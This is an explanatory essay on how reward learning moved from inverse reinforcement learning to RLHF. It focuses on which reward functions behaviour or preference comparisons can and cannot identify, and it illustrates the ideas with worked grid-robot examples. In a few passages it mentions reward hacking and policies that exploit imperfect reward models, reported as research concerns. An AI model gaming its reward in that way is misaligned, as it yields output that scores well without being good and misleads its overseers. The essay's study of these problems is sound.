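# How the move from inverse reinforcement learning to RLHF changed concerns about reward identifiability

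## Reward functions, inverse reinforcement learning and preference comparisons

In machine learning, reward learning means inferring a goal from evidence about what people want. Some goals are easy to write down, such as winning at chess, where a program gets one point for a win and none for a loss. But no one has a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate driver, so researchers gather evidence from people, fit a numerical score to it, and train a program to maximize that score.

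The evidence has mainly been either behavior or comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm observes someone's actions and infers which score would explain them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT, people look at two outputs and pick the better one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2025) treats the underlying problem as the same in both but adds that people often regard them as separate fields. IRL theorists asked which scores their data could never distinguish, while people working on RLHF have mostly asked whether the labels are right, whether the comparisons cover the responses that matter, and what happens when a model is trained too hard on an imperfect score.

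### Rewards and policies

In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and moves to a neighboring square at each step. It earns 6 points for entering the bottom right corner, two moves from the start, and 10 points for entering the top right corner, four moves from the start. Entering either corner ends the run, and every other move earns nothing.

The squares are the states and the moves are the actions. The schedule of payments is the reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, step or response, with higher numbers for what people want. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Examples are "go right until you hit the wall" and "roll a die at every square to choose a move". A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the starting point, the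 reward function and a discount rate.

The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the longer they take to arrive. The total that a run earns, its return, is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. With γ at 0.9, walking straight to the near corner earns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, because the payment comes on the second move. Walking to the far corner earns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so here it heads for the far corner. Lower γ to 0.7 and the sums become 4.2 and 3.43, and the optimal policy heads for the near corner instead. The payments have not changed. Anyone who wants to reason from the robot's route back to the payments therefore has to know the discount rate, or assume one.

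The value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally from then on. If the robot is in the middle of the bottom row and γ is again 0.9, moving up has a value of 8.1, because the far corner is then two moves away. Moving right collects 6 immediately. Moving left, back to the start, has a value of 6.56.

### Running the decision-maker backwards

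Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a known reward function, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) the reward function is unknown. The first formal treatment, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe IRL as inverting a model of how the expert plans. Such a model predicts behavior from a reward function, so inverting it means finding the reward functions that would have produced the observed behavior.

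The forward model is an assumption, and the whole inference leans on it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count three as standard:

- Optimal: the person takes only actions with the highest value.
- Boltzmann-rational: the person may take any action, but takes higher-valued ones exponentially more often.
- Maximum causal entropy: the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices as random as possible.

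The optimal model is the strictest of these, because a single slip contradicts it. The Boltzmann model treats slips as noise. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of it in which the probability of an action is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a'))},$$

where α expresses how much confidence the observer has in the expert's ability to pick good actions. A very large α gives nearly optimal behavior, and an α close to zero gives behavior close to random. For the robot in the middle of the bottom row, α = 1 gives a 75% chance of moving up, 16% of moving left and 9% of moving right.

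An observer who can't see the payments thinks the real reward function is as likely as a swapped one, with 10 points in the near corner and 6 in the far corner. The robot moves up. That move had a probability of 75% under the real payments and only about 12% under the swapped ones, so Bayes' rule raises the observer's credence in the real payments from 50% to 87%. Ramachandran and Amir's method does the same with a whole sequence of moves and a continuous range of possible rewards. They assume that the expert's choice depends only on the current state, so the probabilities of successive moves multiply.

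The maximum causal entropy model resembles the Boltzmann model but differs in how the agent values the future. A Boltzmann-rational agent errs now but computes values as though it will act perfectly from the next step on. A maximum causal entropy agent computes values that allow for its own future randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveler choosing between a direct train and a route with several connections, which is slightly faster if the traveler makes every connection but slower otherwise. Someone who allows for their own mistakes may well take the direct train, even though a flawless traveler would not.

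### From demonstrations to comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning requires someone who can do the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that people often cannot, for example when the task is controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. But people can recognize good behavior they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on it, collecting new comparisons as its behavior changed.

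The now standard version of RLHF for language models follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. It still begins with demonstrations. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and developers fine-tune a language model to imitate them before collecting comparisons. In RLHF, a policy is a rule giving the probability of each response to each prompt, so this fine-tuned model is already a policy. Developers use it as the starting point and, later, as the reference against which they measure change.

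Developers draw a prompt $x$ and sample two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, usually from the fine-tuned model, and an annotator marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked for the name of the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The label records only which response the annotator preferred, not why or by how much. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank several responses at a time, which is quicker because a ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons.

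Turning such labels into numbers takes another model of human choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If $y_1$ has a reward one point higher than $y_2$, the probability that $y_1$ is preferred is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With equal rewards it is 50%, and with a gap of three points it is about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Because the probability depends only on the gap, rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same labels as rewards of 101 and 100.

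The reward model is the learned function that scores responses in place of the true, unobserved reward. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. They then adjust it to minimize the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all the comparisons, where σ is the logistic function from the previous formula. Suppose the reward model scores one response a point above the other. If the annotator chose the higher-scored response, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the annotator chose the other, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward each other. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, as Liu and colleagues note, the procedure is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses'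 features.

The reward model approximates the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and they say explicitly that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

In the last step, developers train the policy to produce responses that score well. They do not let it chase the score without limit, because the reward model is only a stand-in and a policy can find responses that score highly without being good. So they subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

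$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it started from. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under π and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, the training code often includes the penalty in the reward. If a response has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points of reward.

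The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely at the start, and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-scored response ends up with a probability of 73% when β = 1, 88% when β = 0.5, and above 99.99% when β = 0.1. The exponential weighting is the same as in the Boltzmann-rational model of IRL, with the reference policy supplying the starting odds.

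### Many steps and single responses

In the move from IRL to RLHF for language models, people began supplying choices instead of demonstrations, and the length of the task also changed. These two changes are easy to confuse. The 2017 work with video clips made only the first, since its robots and game players still acted over many steps in an environment that responded to them.

| | IRL | Comparisons of clips (2017) | RLHF for language models |
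|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Demonstrations of the task | A choice between two clips | A choice between two responses |
| What the reward scores | Each step | Each step, summed over the clip | A whole response |
| Assumed link from reward to data | Optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy behavior | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry |
| Does an action change the next situation? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
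| Discounting | Usually | None within a clip | Usually none |

How to interpret the data depends on the length of the task. When the grid robot moves up from the middle of the bottom row, it earns no reward for the move itself. An observer can make sense of the move only by knowing where it leads, so interpreting one step always depends on the layout of the grid and on everything that might happen later. The usual language-model setting has only one step. Lambert describes it as one prompt, drawn from a dataset, and one completion, which earns a single reward and does not affect the next prompt. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, because the player sees some context and pulls one lever for a reward.

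By convention, the standard RLHF setup treats a whole response as one action, although a language model produces it word by word and each word could be treated as a step. This convention does not fit multi-turn conversations well, or coding agents, whose actions change the files they later read. Lambert notes that developers can model multi-turn exchanges as longer tasks. Developers of current models also combine RLHF with other methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, where the reward does not come from human comparisons.

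### Terms for what can go wrong

Partial identifiability means that several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. For example, someone who watched the grid robot act optimally forever could not tell whether its rewards were 10 and 6 or 20 and 12.

Misspecification is a mismatch between how people act or choose and the assumed model of how they do. If the robot has a discount factor of 0.7 and walks to the near corner, an observer who assumes optimal behavior with a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the near corner's reward is at least 81% of the far corner's, when it is 60%.

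A constraint is binding if relaxing it, with everything else fixed, would improve the result. If doubling the number of comparisons doesn't improve the trained policy, but labeling the same comparisons more carefully does, then label quality is the binding constraint, rather than the number of comparisons.

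## How the research questions changed between 2017 and 2025

Researchers have known since the start of inverse reinforcement learning that many rewards can explain the same behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who worked out an exact version of the problem in 2021, trace the observation to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Russell and Andrew Ng called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They considered it a key issue even for an observer who knows the expert's entire policy.

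The grid robot shows how large that set can be. If the near corner gives reward $n$ and the far corner gives reward $f$, then with γ at 0.9, walking to the far corner is optimal whenever $0.729f \geq 0.9n$, or $n \leq 0.81f$. The true rewards of 6 and 10 satisfy this, but so do 0 and 10, 8 and 10, and −5 and 1. Even 0 and 0 satisfy it, since every walk is optimal when both rewards are zero.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, among the reward functions that explain the behavior, one that maximizes the difference in return between the observed policy and worse policies. Suppose the rewards at the far and near corners, $f$ and $n$, must lie between 0 and 10, and the worse policy is walking to the near corner. The difference in return, $0.729f - 0.9n$, is then largest when $f$ is 10 and $n$ is 0. That reward function explains the robot's walk perfectly but is wrong about the near corner,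 where the true reward is 6. The error has no effect while the far corner stays open. If someone blocks it, a robot trained on the inferred reward function gets no reward for going anywhere.

### Comparisons and the price of feedback

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues took up a different problem, which was how to teach an agent a task that nobody can demonstrate. They wanted a method that would work on large problems, learn from non-experts, and need little feedback. They focused mostly on reducing the amount of feedback, because deep reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience and nobody can score all of it.

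"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described a method that asked for human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to the results of training on the real reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. For an Atari game, the paper estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labels, and concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns.

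The standard of success had changed too. On tasks with a known reward, Christiano and colleagues measured how much of that reward the trained agent earned, and the learned reward function mattered only as a means to earning it. When a program answered 1,400 comparisons according to the true reward, the resulting agents did slightly better on the robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward itself. They thought this was likely because the learned function also rewarded behavior that usually leads to reward later. Rewarding that behavior is an error if the goal is to recover the true reward, even though it is useful for training a robot.

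Christiano and colleagues spent only about a sentence on non-uniqueness, remarking that their learning problem leaves the position of the rewards underdetermined, so they rescaled the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. They also allowed for human error. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a person facing a ten-point gap in reward picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 tries. Real people make mistakes more often than that, even when the answer is obvious, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which puts the error rate at about 5% for even the clearest pair.

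Christiano and colleagues were most concerned by a failure that came from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long volleys. They explained that the agent's situations change as it learns, so a reward function fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. An IRL theorist might have described the same failure as ambiguity, because the early clips fitted both the real score and a reward that only punishes lost points, and the two differ in situations that the agent reached later. For Christiano and colleagues, the practical lesson was to keep asking for comparisons as the agent improves.

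Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the approach into a research program. They made two assumptions: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. They deliberately set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine them. Then they named five challenges:

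- getting enough feedback at an affordable cost;
- keeping the reward model accurate in situations unlike those in its training data;
- reward hacking, where the agent collects reward through loopholes;
- outcomes so costly that the agent must avoid them even while learning;
- the "reward-result gap", where an agent behaves badly although its reward is right.

The list does not include reward equivalence. Leike and colleagues wrote that infinite data from the right distribution would be enough to learn the correct reward function, given a large enough model, which in the extreme case could be a lookup table. This appears to deny partial identifiability outright.

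Leike and colleagues called a reward "correct" if it created no incentives for unwanted behavior. Many functions could meet that description, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. To show that at least one exists, they imagined a function that gives the agent reward every few steps if its whole history so far is acceptable, and none otherwise. The "right distribution" condition also reduces the conflict, because comparisons that covered every situation an agent might reach would leave rival rewards far less room to differ in ways that matter. They treated getting such data, and generalizing from a practical amount of it, as the hard part.

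"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) defined the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. This definition has the same identifiability problem as earlier work. Ng and Russell had shown that perfect inverse reinforcement learning recovers a whole set of reward functions, so the gap has no single value. The definition still served its purpose, which was to name failures such as an agent exploring too little.

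### Language models and the people who label them

In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts, a task on which people hold opinions about quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries and tested whether training on preferences would beat imitating human-written summaries, which it did.

In earlier work at OpenAI, labelers and researchers had different ideas of a good summary, and the resulting model wrote summaries that the labelers liked and the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training the labelers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring how often they agreed with researchers. They defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". In IRL, the true reward belongs to the person being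 observed, and the algorithm cannot see it directly. Stiennon and colleagues could use their own judgment to mark a label as wrong, which made label quality something they could measure and manage.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also tested how far its reward model could be trusted, since the model had seen only a narrow range of summaries. As policies were optimized more strongly against an early version of it, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the predicted preference kept rising. A smaller test showed that a reward model can agree with people overall and still reward something different. Labelers made minimal edits to improve summaries, and the larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edits also made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of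 the time, against 76.4% for people, because it had learned to favor length.

In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues dealt with non-uniqueness only briefly. They noted that the loss does not change when every reward shifts by the same amount, so they set the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations to zero. A brief treatment suits this particular ambiguity because it does not affect the trained policy. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies every response's weight in the formula for the best policy by $e^{c/\beta}$, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

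"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) discusses at length whose preferences were used. Its section "Who are we aligning to?" lists the labelers, the researchers, and the customers who supplied the prompts, and notes that those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. To save money, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, which made it hard to see where contractors would have disagreed.

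Ouyang and colleagues raised the same concerns about coverage and labels when they explained InstructGPT's mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories and mentioned only at the end that there was no hard evidence for them. The researchers suspected that models accept false premises because few training prompts contained any. They also thought that the model's habit of hedging came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward humility about what one knows. They thought that collecting data designed to provoke such mistakes could greatly reduce both problems.

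By 2023 there was enough of this work to fill long surveys. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the method's limits that, without assistance, it works only for tasks people can reliably judge, and that it often learns what correlates with human approval instead of what causes it. The second limit is close to the question Ng and Russell asked. For example, a reward for being well argued and a reward for sounding confident may rank every pair of responses in a dataset the same way, in which case no one can tell from the labels which quality the annotators cared about.

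*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogued problems with RLHF, and some of its 32 authors had come from inverse reinforcement learning and knew the theory of reward inference. Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had helped devise cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot tries to maximize a human's reward without being told what it is. Christiano and colleagues had described their own method as an instance of that game. David Krueger had worked on the 2018 reward-modeling agenda.

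### Theory that arrived after the practice

If RLHF had simply replaced IRL, work on identifiability should have tailed off after 2017. Much of the exact theory came later.

| Year | Which rewards can data tell apart? | Learning from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Ng and Russell: optimal behavior, with rewards that depend only on the state | |
| 2010 | A special class of environments, called linearly solvable | |
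| 2017 | | Christiano and colleagues: games and simulated robots |
| 2018 | | Leike and colleagues: a research program |
| 2020 | | Stiennon and colleagues: summaries |
| 2021 | Cao and colleagues: maximum causal entropy behavior | |
| 2022 | | Ouyang and colleagues: InstructGPT |
| 2023 | Skalse and colleagues: Boltzmann-rational behavior, and comparisons | Casper and colleagues: open problems |
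| 2024 | Skalse and Abate: ambiguity combined with wrong models of behavior | |

The later theorists also asked what extra data would help. Cao and colleagues considered an expert who keeps the same reward but acts under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. The grid robot roughly illustrates why this works. When γ is 0.9, it walks to the far corner, so the near corner's reward is at most 0.81 times the far corner's. When γ is 0.7, it walks to the near corner, so the ratio is at least 0.49. The true ratio is 0.6.

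According to Skalse and colleagues, no one before them had formally characterized the ambiguity that remains when a reward function is inferred from comparisons of trajectories. Their paper appeared in 2023, six years after Christiano and colleagues trained agents on such comparisons and a year after InstructGPT. Practitioners therefore started without a finished theory of this kind of data, rather than abandoning one.

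The two lines of work remained connected. Russell co-wrote both the 2000 paper and the 2023 one. Skalse and colleagues also present their framework as an answer to an open problem from the 2018 agenda, in which Leike and colleagues asked which kinds of feedback suit which tasks. Someone who knows what a dataset can't reveal about the reward, and which of those details a given use doesn't require, can choose data accordingly.

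Still, Joar Skalse writes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay introducing this line of research, that few people work on it and that some ask why anyone would study reinforcement learning now that there are language models. Skalse replies that imitation and prompting keep a system close to what people already know how to do. A chess program trained on human games may become slightly better than its teachers by combining their best play, but it needs something to maximize if it is to invent new strategies. Skalse adds that developers who give a powerful system a learned reward should know whether their method of learning it is reliable. Skalse also asks whether running RLHF forever would guarantee a good reward function. Leike and colleagues had roughly assumed that it would, as long as the data came from the right distribution.

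Skalse was recruiting for the field, so the remark about how few people work in it is an insider's impression. The practical papers show only what some influential authors considered worth a section or half a sentence. Only a count of papers by topic and year could show how much the whole field's attention shifted.

Identifiability has since returned to the RLHF literature as a topic in statistics. Liu and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that comparisons can leave more than a constant shift undetermined. If a reward model is a weighted sum of features, the data determine only those combinations of weights that affect the differences between compared responses. For example, if the two responses in every pair have the same length, no number of labels can determine the weight on length. Like the earlier practitioners, Liu and colleagues suggest fixing a normalization or interpreting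 the learned reward only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

### Human preferences in 2026

Liu and colleagues still call RLHF a central framework for aligning language models, and they describe training a reward model and then a policy as the standard approach. But they also review methods that drop the separate reward model, replace the human annotators, or use no preferences.

Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, keeps the comparisons and drops the reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy, rearranged to give the reward:

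$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

Suppose two responses were equally likely before training, and with β at 0.5 the trained policy gives one a probability of 88% and the other 12%. The natural logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, and multiplying it by β gives 1, so the policy's implied reward for the first response is one point higher. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. A model trained this way still depends on human preferences and a learned reward, even though no separate network computes the scores.

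In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the judgments. In Constitutional AI, one version of this method, the model follows written principles. This reduces the need for human labels, but people still have to choose the principles. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict. If developers then fit a reward model to the AI's comparisons, those comparisons leave the same ambiguities as human ones.

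Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is a bigger change. A program determines the reward by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code, so nobody has to infer it, but someone still has to decide that passing those checks is the right goal.

A survey of methods can show which ones are available to developers, but not how much any particular model's training depends on each. The choice depends partly on the task. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from customers, about 57% were for open-ended generation and brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically. Those figures predate the wide use of coding agents, and a program can at least partly check code. It can't check a short story or a list of ideas in the same way, so the reward still has to come from somebody's judgment, expressed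 either in individual comparisons or as written principles.

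## Reward equivalence and what unlimited data leave undetermined

Whether a gap in the data matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate contrast two reasons for using inverse reinforcement learning. If the goal is to learn an expert's real intentions, the inferred reward must match them, but if the goal is to have a machine imitate the expert, the reward only needs to help the imitation. Skalse and colleagues turned this observation into a test that applies to any kind of data and any use of a reward.

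### Sorting rewards into classes

We can treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns everything an observer with unlimited data would learn. If the observer watches optimal behavior, $f(R)$ is the optimal policy for $R$. If the observer collects comparisons, $f(R)$ is the probability of each answer to each comparison. When $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can distinguish the two rewards, so $f$ sorts reward functions into equivalence classes.

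A use of the reward also sorts reward functions into classes. Let $g$ be the function that takes a reward function and returns what the user wants to compute from it, such as a policy. Two rewards with the same $g$ are interchangeable for that purpose. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use if, for every pair of reward functions,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

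Reward functions that the data source cannot distinguish must be equivalent for the intended use, though the data may distinguish more finely than that use requires.

Suppose an observer knows that the grid robot has one of four reward functions. The far and near corners are worth 10 and 6 under reward A, 20 and 12 under B, 10 and 0 under C, and 6 and 10 under D. With γ at 0.9, the classes are as follows.

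| | Classes |
|---|---|
| Data: the robot behaves optimally | {A, B, C}, {D} |
| Data: noiseless rankings of whole walks | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |
| Data: the robot is Boltzmann-rational, with α = 1 | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} |
| Use: choosing a route in the same grid | {A, B, C}, {D} |
| Use: choosing a route when the far corner is blocked | {A, B, D}, {C} |

Watching an optimal robot is enough to choose a route in the same grid, because the two sets of classes are identical. It isn't enough once the far corner is blocked, because A and C produce the same data but now require different behavior. Rankings of walks would have been enough for both uses, because they distinguish A from C. Under A, a walk to the near corner ranks above wandering forever, while under C the two tie.

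The framework also makes it easy to compare data sources. If an observer can compute one object from another, the computed object is at least as ambiguous as the original. For example, anyone who knows how often a Boltzmann-rational robot makes each move can pick out its most frequent moves, which are the optimal ones. Boltzmann-rational behavior is therefore at least as informative as optimal behavior. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if each of two sources can be used to distinguish rewards that the other cannot, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

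### Changes to a reward that data can miss

To describe an equivalence class, it is enough to list the changes someone can make to a reward function without leaving the class. The most important one is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

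The potential must be zero in any state that ends the run. Suppose the center square of the grid has a potential of 2 and every other square has 0. The robot gains 1.8 for entering the center and loses 2 for leaving it. On a walk that enters the center on the second move and leaves on the third, the gain is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 at the start, and the loss is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. They cancel, so the walk to the far corner still has a return of 7.29.

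The potentials of all the squares between the start and the end cancel in the same way, leaving only the potential of the starting square. If that potential is 3, the return of every walk from there falls by 3. The walk to the far corner now returns 4.29 and the walk to the near corner 2.4, but the difference between them is unchanged. Potential shaping therefore never changes which policies are optimal.

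Redistribution over successor states applies when an action can lead to more than one state. Suppose the floor is slippery and a move has an equal chance of ending on either of two squares. Rewards of 4 and 0 for the two outcomes average 2, as do rewards of 2 and 2, or 10 and −6. An agent that maximizes expected return treats them all alike. Redistribution also allows any reward for a step that can never happen, such as a diagonal jump across the grid.

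Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If that number is 2, rewards of 10 and 6 become 20 and 12, and every return doubles, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### What behavior and comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward function could not be detected from each common data source, even with unlimited data. In the table below, noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the total reward of each option.

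| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal behavior | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy behavior | Potential shaping and redistribution over successor states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to steps that no run can reach |
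| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Any change to impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of any length | Any change to impossible steps, positive scaling and, in some environments, much more |

The first row assumes that the expert sometimes takes every optimal action, so that the observer can see ties. It still allows a great deal of freedom. Skalse and colleagues describe the allowed changes with a function $\Psi$ that gives each state a new value. A new reward function $R_2$ keeps the same optimal actions if there is some $\Psi$ for which

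$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. Optimal actions have to reach the new value, and every other action has to fall short of it, but it doesn't matter by how much.

At the other extreme, noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step, because the fragments can have any length, including zero. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment, which has zero reward, reveals the reward of that step. If people prefer the step 73% of the time, its reward is 1.

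Noisy comparisons of whole runs leave slightly more of the reward undetermined, because every run starts from the same square. If that square has a potential of 3, every run's return falls by 3 and the differences between runs stay the same. These comparisons still provide almost as much information as the exact return of every run.

Boltzmann-rational behavior and noisy comparisons of whole runs leave similar ambiguities about the reward, because some form of potential shaping would not change either kind of data. The move from demonstrations to comparisons therefore did not, by itself, solve the identifiability problem or create a new one.

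### Why errors can be informative

A robot that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfect one does, because under the Boltzmann model, mistakes that lose more reward are less frequent. When the imperfect robot is in the middle of the bottom row and α is 1, it moves up 75% of the time under reward A, 94% under B, 82% under C and 12% under D. A perfect robot would always move up under A, B and C.

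Mistakes that don't depend on the reward give no information about it. Suppose the robot makes its best move 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three available moves at random. It then moves up about 93% of the time under A, B and C. An observer learns which move is best but not how much better it is.

Comparisons work the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option preferred 73% of the time has a reward about one point higher than the alternative, and an option preferred 95% of the time has a reward about three points higher. An annotator who never made a mistake would choose the better option every time in both cases, so the labels would give only the order. Labels from an annotator who picks the wrong option 10% of the time regardless of the gap would also give only the order.

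Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. With unlimited data, an observer sees the same comparison many times and can measure its probability exactly. The results also take the strength of the noise as given. To let it vary, divide the gap by a number τ, called the temperature:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\tau}\right).$$

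A reward gap of one point at a temperature of 1 gives a 73% preference for the higher-reward option, and so does a gap of two points at a temperature of 2. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same constant never changes the predicted choices, so it requires the weights on its different rewards to add up to one. Without a rule like this, comparisons can establish that one gap is three times as large as another, but not the size of either.

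The ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons is harder to characterize. Depending on the environment, rankings of fragments may fix the reward up to positive scaling or allow almost any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zeros at zero. For noiseless rankings of whole runs, Skalse and colleagues identified some of the changes that leave the rankings the same but couldn't rule out others. Skalse later showed that only positive scaling and potential shaping with equal starting potentials leave the rankings the same if they include every conceivable run, even those that the environment makes impossible, and the discount rate is at least 0.5.

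### When comparisons do not fix the best policy

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the assumption that people compare two clips by adding up the rewards in each. It identifies three situations in which even unlimited comparisons between clips of the same length can fail to lead to a reward function with the right optimal policies.

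Even unlimited rankings can leave the reward undetermined if people never make mistakes. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can play safe and earn 0, or take a gamble with an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a person who makes no mistakes would always rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so rankings of these outcomes can't settle what the agent should do.

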